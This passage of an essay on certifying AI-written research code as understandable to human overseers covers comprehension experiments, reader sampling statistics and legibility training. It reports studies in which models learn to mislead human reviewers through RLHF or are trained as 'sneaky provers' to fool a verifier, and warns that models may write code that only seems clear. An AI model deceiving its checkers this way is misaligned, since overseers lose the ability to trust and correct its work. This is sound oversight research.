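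The evidence is mixed on another claim, that people don't notice the debt. In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, people who said they understood their code better generally did better on the tests. But 18 of the 33 people whose ratings Oertel and colleagues analysed gave the same rating to their own code and the chat-made code, even though the group as a whole did worse on the chat-made code. An overseer could take a low rating as a warning, but shouldn't be reassured by a high one.

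It is also uncertain whether AI causes people to lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin showed that developers using AI learned less about a new library, but this doesn't show that they lost existing skills. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 students in which those who routinely used and trusted AI reported less reflection and critical thinking, but students who reflect less may be more inclined to rely on AI.

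Storey's version, about teams, is the hardest to measure and probably the most relevant to AI-written research code. A project can survive if one person doesn't understand a function, as long as someone else does. To find out whether anyone does, researchers would have to test everyone on the team about the same system, and repeat the tests as people leave and the code changes. So far, the evidence about teams is mainly practitioners' accounts. Some report that AI-written code has made maintenance harder and left knowledge scattered among colleagues. They may well be right, but nobody has yet compared their teams with similar ones that use less AI.

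## Deciding whether AI-written research code can be certified as understandable

A team that wants firmer evidence than practitioners' accounts could try to certify its code by stating, with a known error rate, that specific kinds of readers can do a specific task with it. Anyone who doubts the claim can repeat the test with more readers of the same kind, which isn't possible with a readability score of 0.69 alone.

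### What a certificate must name

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) repeats an early list by Brooks of four things that affect comprehension: what the program does, its text, the programmer's task and differences between individuals. It also mentions a catalogue by Siegmund of 39 factors that may influence the results of an experiment. A certificate can't cover all 39, but it needs at least six items. For `count_high`, they might look like this:

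| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Readers | Engineers who have passed a short Python test and have never seen the function |
| Task | Predict the result for five inputs, including a missing row and a score equal to the limit |
| Code covered | This version of the function and of the code that sets `ok` |
| Time allowed | Five minutes, without running the code |
| Pass mark | All five answers right |
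| Error rate | At 95% confidence, at least 90% of such readers would pass |

Job titles and years of experience are poor indicators of how well someone reads code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated coding skill was associated with 37% less time per error found. After adjusting for skill, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. The sample was small, so the second figure may not hold elsewhere, but a short qualifying test would probably be more informative than a CV.

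Whether code is certified can depend on the pass mark. In the data that De Silva and colleagues reanalysed, readers passed in 49% of the evaluations if two right answers out of three were enough, and in 18% if they needed all three. Wyrich and colleagues found that researchers don't clearly agree on what makes a comprehension experiment valid, so a team should publish its questions and marking rules with the certificate.

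A team can err by certifying code that readers don't understand or by refusing to certify code that they do, so the error rate has two parts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) defines both for a related problem, in which a person questions a language model before deciding whether to accept its claim. In the paper, a review is certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, even though certifying opaque research code is usually much worse than requesting an unnecessary rewrite.

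### Comparing the measures with these requirements

| Measure | What it can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity metric | The code covered and a limit | Readers, task, time and error rate |
| Readability model | An error rate for predicting ratings | A task, and evidence that ratings predict success at it |
| Model trained on test answers | All six items in principle | A low error rate on new code |
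| Model that compares two snippets | The easier of two versions | A pass mark for either version |
| Eye or brain recording | Readers, task and time | A threshold that separates right from wrong answers |
| Language model's verdict | A judgment of any code | An error rate measured against people |
| Reader's own claim | A named reader | A task that could show the claim to be false |
| Questions or planted errors | All six items | Results for other readers, tasks and versions |

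A team could measure the error rate of a complexity limit by testing readers on code above and below it. This would require many readers and many programs, and the weak correlations found so far suggest that the error rate would be high.

A model trained on people's answers to comprehension tests seems the most promising automatic measure, but the best such model on Scalabrino and colleagues' data was wrong about a third of the time. A team might still hope to use such a model to approve most modules (files or groups of related functions) and test people on the rest.

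### What a screening model would let through

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 modules and 20% of them are opaque, meaning that the intended reviewers would usually fail a test on them. This share is an assumption, since nobody knows the true one. Suppose also that a model classifies 67% of the clear modules and 67% of the opaque ones correctly:

| | Model passes | Model flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
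| Clear modules | 536 | 264 | 800 |
| Opaque modules | 66 | 134 | 200 |
| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

Of the 602 modules the model passes, 66 (11%) are opaque, compared with 20% before screening. About a third of the modules it flags are opaque, so the model would be some help in deciding what to review first. But a certificate that is wrong for one module in nine isn't much use. To reduce the share of opaque modules among those it passes to 1%, the model would have to correctly classify about 96% of opaque modules and 96% of understandable ones.

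The result also depends on what share of the modules are opaque to begin with. If the share were 5%, 2.5% of the modules that passed would be opaque, compared with 33% if the share were 50%. The team therefore can't work out the error rate of its certificates from the model's accuracy alone. It also has to estimate the share of opaque modules by testing people, which the model was meant to avoid.

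### How many readers a direct test needs

Testing people on the code itself avoids this problem. If a proportion p of all suitable readers would pass, the chance that n independent readers all pass is:

pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 29, this is 0.047. So if the true success rate were 90% or lower, 29 passes out of 29 would happen less than 5% of the time. A perfect result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 90%. Higher standards need many more readers:

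| Success rate to establish | Readers needed if all of them pass |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

The result holds only for that task and that kind of reader. Twenty-nine engineers who can predict the output of `count_high` may not be able to repair it, and if all 29 know a library the code uses, their success doesn't show that people who don't know the library could do the same. The readers must also be independent. If they all ask the same AI assistant what a function does, one wrong explanation could mislead them all.

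Even clear code would often fail this test. If 95% of suitable readers would pass, the chance that all 29 pass is only 23%. A team could allow one failure, but it would need 46 readers and would have to decide this in advance. If it kept testing new groups until one got a perfect result, the 95% confidence would no longer apply.

Recruiting readers is the main difficulty. The median experiment in Wyrich and colleagues' review had 34 participants, so certifying one program with 29 readers takes nearly as many people as a typical published study. Oertel and colleagues' participants spent just over 4 minutes searching an unseen method for errors. At that rate, 29 readers would need a combined 2 hours per method, and 1,000 methods would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

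A small team only needs to know whether its own overseers can understand the code, so it can instead test one overseer on 29 randomly chosen modules. This takes about 2 hours if each module is as short as those methods. If the overseer passes every time, the same arithmetic supports the claim that this person would pass on at least 90% of the modules. In a codebase of 1,000 modules, 100 could still be opaque to the overseer, and any of those could contain an error that ruins an experiment.

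### What is different about research code

Most comprehension experiments use short methods that readers can judge on their own, but a research result often depends on several files, a dataset and a set of experimental settings. Suppose a team tests how often two AI models do something harmful, and counts a run as harmful if its score is above a limit. One file contains `count_high`, another sets `ok`, a settings file contains the limit, and a third program calculates the rate:

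```python
rate = count_high(rows, settings["limit"]) / len(rows)
```

Each model has 100 runs. Five of the first model's runs crash and 30 of the second's do, and both models are harmful in 20% of the runs that finish. `count_high` skips the crashed runs, but `len(rows)` includes them. The program therefore reports 19% for the first model and 14% for the second. The second looks safer only because it crashes more often.

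The program reports no error, and a test of `count_high` alone would pass. A reader could understand each file correctly and still miss the problem, because it lies in how the files fit together. A customer may notice a wrong invoice, but researchers usually run an experiment because they don't know the answer, so 14% may look reasonable to them. A certificate for research code should therefore cover the whole path from the raw data to the published number, including the settings and the version of the data.

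Even a reader who can trace the whole path may not know why a method works. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to maths problems that a smaller model could check. The large model sometimes had to help and sometimes had to deceive. In Python, their main rule for rewarding it would look roughly like this:

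```python
def reward(score, average, correct, helpful):
    v = score - average
    if v <= 0:
        return -1
    return v if correct == helpful else -v
```

Here `score` is how convincing the small model found a solution, and `average` is the mean score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A programmer could learn in a minute to predict the output. But the −1 conflicts with the researchers' theory, in which a solution that fits the assigned role should always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. In the code, a correct but unconvincing solution from a helpful model gets −1, while a wrong and slightly convincing one might get −0.1.

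Kirchner and colleagues kept the rule because training went better with it. An alternative closer to the theory did worse. They have only a hypothesis about why, and they say they may not have tuned the alternative well enough. A certifier could honestly state that readers know what this function does and which experiment supports it, but not that they know why it works.

Evidence about how well people understand research code is thin. Cabral, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of SOLID Design Principles on Machine Learning Code Understanding*, found no earlier comprehension studies of machine-learning code. They point out that data scientists often have little training in software engineering and many work in notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results. Notebooks suit quick experiments but can lead to poor coding habits and results that are hard to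 reproduce. People can run a notebook's parts out of order, so someone reading from top to bottom may not be following the steps that produced the result.

One experiment used notebook code from a working system that warns oil refineries when strong smells are likely to bother the neighbours. The researchers randomly assigned 100 data scientists, both students and professionals, to see either the original code or a version reorganised according to the five SOLID design principles, one of which is that each class should have a single responsibility. People who saw the reorganised code rated it significantly easier to understand.

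This was a reasonably large experiment on real industrial code, but it measured perceived understanding. Participants rated how hard the code was and whether it had the benefits SOLID is supposed to bring, but the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict what the code did. The researchers also used a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The result is a reason to try reorganising machine-learning code, but it doesn't provide an error rate that an overseer could use.

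### Training models to write output that people can check

Besides testing code, a team could train models to write programs that are easier to check. Training models to win people's approval can make their programs harder to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reviewers misjudged 31.3% of programs before such training and 45.7% after it.

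Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is an early attempt to train for checking. They wanted solutions with two properties. Completeness means that the checker accepts the helpful model's solutions and that these are correct, and soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, however convincing. The training repeats three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions are correct.
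2. Train a large model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that it learns to catch the latest tricks.

The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions became so strange that the contractors grew slower and less accurate. With the three-step method, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. This is encouraging because people benefited even though the judge in training was a small model.

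The improvement came with a loss of accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. The method also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but training became unstable with a much smaller one. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read.

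All of this work used grade-school maths problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues left code for future work. The need for known answers is a serious obstacle for research code. A team can check whether a sorting function sorts, but it can't reward a model for getting the right result from a new experiment, because nobody knows that result yet.

Later work suggests that the legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model to solve maths problems and then trained a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the older method. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have done worse partly because it had no room to reason before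 writing its solution.

The study didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Its standard for a faithful rewrite is also too weak for code, because it requires only the same final answer. A rewritten program would have to behave like the original on every input that matters, including a list with missing rows. Otherwise, an overseer might approve the clear version while the team runs an original that behaves differently. The simplest solution is to run the version that people have reviewed.

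There is better evidence about people in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024). They used GPT-4 to split faulty programs into smaller pieces with descriptions, and measured how well 30 programmers could repair them. Their measure, assistive value, adds up the quality of the program over the time that someone works on it:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

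where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes and T is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it completely. With 40 minutes allowed, a fix after 20 minutes gives 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 28, and a fix after 10 minutes gives 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 34.

The researchers collected examples of splits that had helped or hindered people, along with the programmers' comments, and gave them to GPT-4 so that it could criticise, revise and choose between new splits. Experts then fully repaired 90% of the programs instead of 57%, and less experienced programmers repaired 63% instead of 30%. The less experienced group also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests on average.

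The gains were mostly on hard problems, which may help explain why Tempero and colleagues didn't find a benefit from splitting up a method. How the program is split also matters, since people helped by the trained system did better than people given programs split by a mechanical rule that moved every `if` statement and loop into its own function. When programmers had to say which of two splits would help more, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had examples of people's repairs to learn from, was right 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4 did better still. A team should therefore choose a layout by testing it on people rather than asking them which one looks clearer.

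This is the most useful of these training studies for an overseer because it measured what people could do with code. But competitive programming problems come with precise descriptions and tests, so the participants knew what the code should do, whereas deciding that is often the hard part of research code.

To make output more like what people write, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, reward a model both for correct answers and for output that a second model can't distinguish from human work. Resembling human code isn't enough to make code understandable, though familiar-looking code might be easier to review. The Java methods that most of Scalabrino and colleagues' readers failed to understand came from well-known human-written projects.

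Another approach relies less on people reading the code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model with rewards from program verifiers, tools that prove whether code meets a formal specification. The model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. An overseer can read the specification instead of the program if the specification covers everything they care about. However, a specification for `count_high` could correctly require it to ignore missing rows, and the proof would not cover the program that later divides by `len(rows)`.

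A proof also doesn't make code clear. De Silva and colleagues mention their earlier study, which found only a small correlation between how easily tools could verify code and how well people understood it. So the overseer still needs to understand the specification, and a team could test that the same way it tests understanding of code.

A team will probably have to keep checking that its reward still works, whichever reward it chooses. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable. If so, a model trained to satisfy last year's reviewers, or a small model that imitates those reviewers, could learn to write code that seems clear to them but isn't. Finding out would require new tests of how well people understand the code.

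### A procedure that a research team could use

A team can't test 29 people on every function, but it can combine cheap scores with direct tests of the overseers it has:

1. List the results that people will rely on, and trace the files, settings and data behind each.
2. Calculate complexity metrics and review the outliers first. Also draw a random sample of the remaining modules, because the metrics will miss some opaque ones.
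3. Ask each reviewer what the code returns for unusual inputs, which settings would change the result, and why each important step is there.
4. Plant errors in a copy of the code and ask the reviewer to find them.
5. Record the six items of the certificate, and repeat the test when the code, the settings or the data change.

The team should hide the metrics from the coding agent, and from reviewers until they have answered the questions. Someone can get the correct answers to questions about behaviour by running the program. Answers to questions about purpose have to come from a person who knows why the experiment was designed that way. If nobody on the team can answer those, the team has found an important gap in its own understanding before testing any reviewers.

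Oertel and colleagues used five kinds of planted error that would also work here: numbers off by one, altered conditions, altered arithmetic, one named value swapped for another, and changes to the order in which code runs. They left out syntax errors, which a computer can catch. A research team should add errors typical of its own field, such as dropping crashed runs from one part of a calculation, reading a setting from the wrong file, or letting test data into the training set.

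Reviewers shouldn't know how many errors were planted, and some copies of the code should contain none. The pass mark must also limit false alarms, since a reviewer who flagged every line would find every error. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found only about two-thirds of the errors planted in code they hadn't seen before, so a team that demands a perfect score should expect many failures.

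Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 4 real ones. If real errors are just as easy to find, the reviewers have found about 80% of those too, so there were about five and one remains. Real errors are probably harder to find, because the people who wrote and tested the code have already missed them, so more than one could well remain.

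Testing 100 modules from a codebase of 1,000 would take roughly 58 hours, assuming the times below. The team tests the 70 modules with the most extreme scores and 30 drawn at random from the other 930. Two reviewers spend 10 minutes each on every tested module, and preparing the questions and planted errors takes another 15 minutes per module. If both reviewers pass the tests on all 30 random modules, the team can be 95% confident that both would pass on at least 90% of the 930. Large modules would take much longer than 10 minutes, and the estimate leaves out tests of how the modules work together.

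Those tests matter most for research code, and dividing them among reviewers may not work. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, described by Zhang and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. At least one reviewer should therefore follow each important result from the data to the published number.

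An AI assistant could speed up a review by answering the reviewer's questions. But Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, an explanation counts as evidence only after the person has carried out a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, someone who doubts that a conference schedule is free of conflicts can check one of its requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records.

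A reviewer could check results in the same way, by picking rows of a results table at random and recalculating each from the original logs. If at least 10% of the rows were wrong and the reviewer made no mistakes, 29 checks would have a more than 95% chance of finding a wrong row. They would almost certainly miss a single wrong row in 1,000.

More checks also give a correct result more chances to fail. If a reviewer wrongly reports a problem in 2% of checks, a correct table has only a 56% chance of passing 29 checks. It makes sense to have a second person repeat any failed check before rejecting the result. Zhang and colleagues have tested their scheme only in simulations with language models playing both parts, so nobody knows how often real reviewers would make such mistakes.

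The strongest practical objection to certification is that reviewers can't keep up with coding agents. If an agent changed 200 functions in a day, a reviewer working at the speed of Oertel and colleagues' participants would need nearly 14 hours to search them once. Anthropic already reports that human review is a bottleneck, and a certificate that lapses with every change would make it worse.

Sampling answers part of this objection. A random sample of 29 modules gives the same upper limit on the percentage of opaque modules whether the codebase has 1,000 modules or 10,000, so a larger codebase doesn't need more testing. But the number of opaque modules within that limit grows from 100 to 1,000. Sampling can also miss a single opaque module that a particular result depends on, so the team should test all the code behind its most important results.

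The team can also limit how much code an agent may change before someone passes a comprehension test on the last batch. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they ask for smaller pieces of code at a time so that they can understand them. The limit would slow the work down, which a team racing competitors may not accept. Such a team should at least mark results as provisional if they depend on code nobody has passed a test on, so that nobody makes a safety decision assuming that a person has understood how the results were produced.
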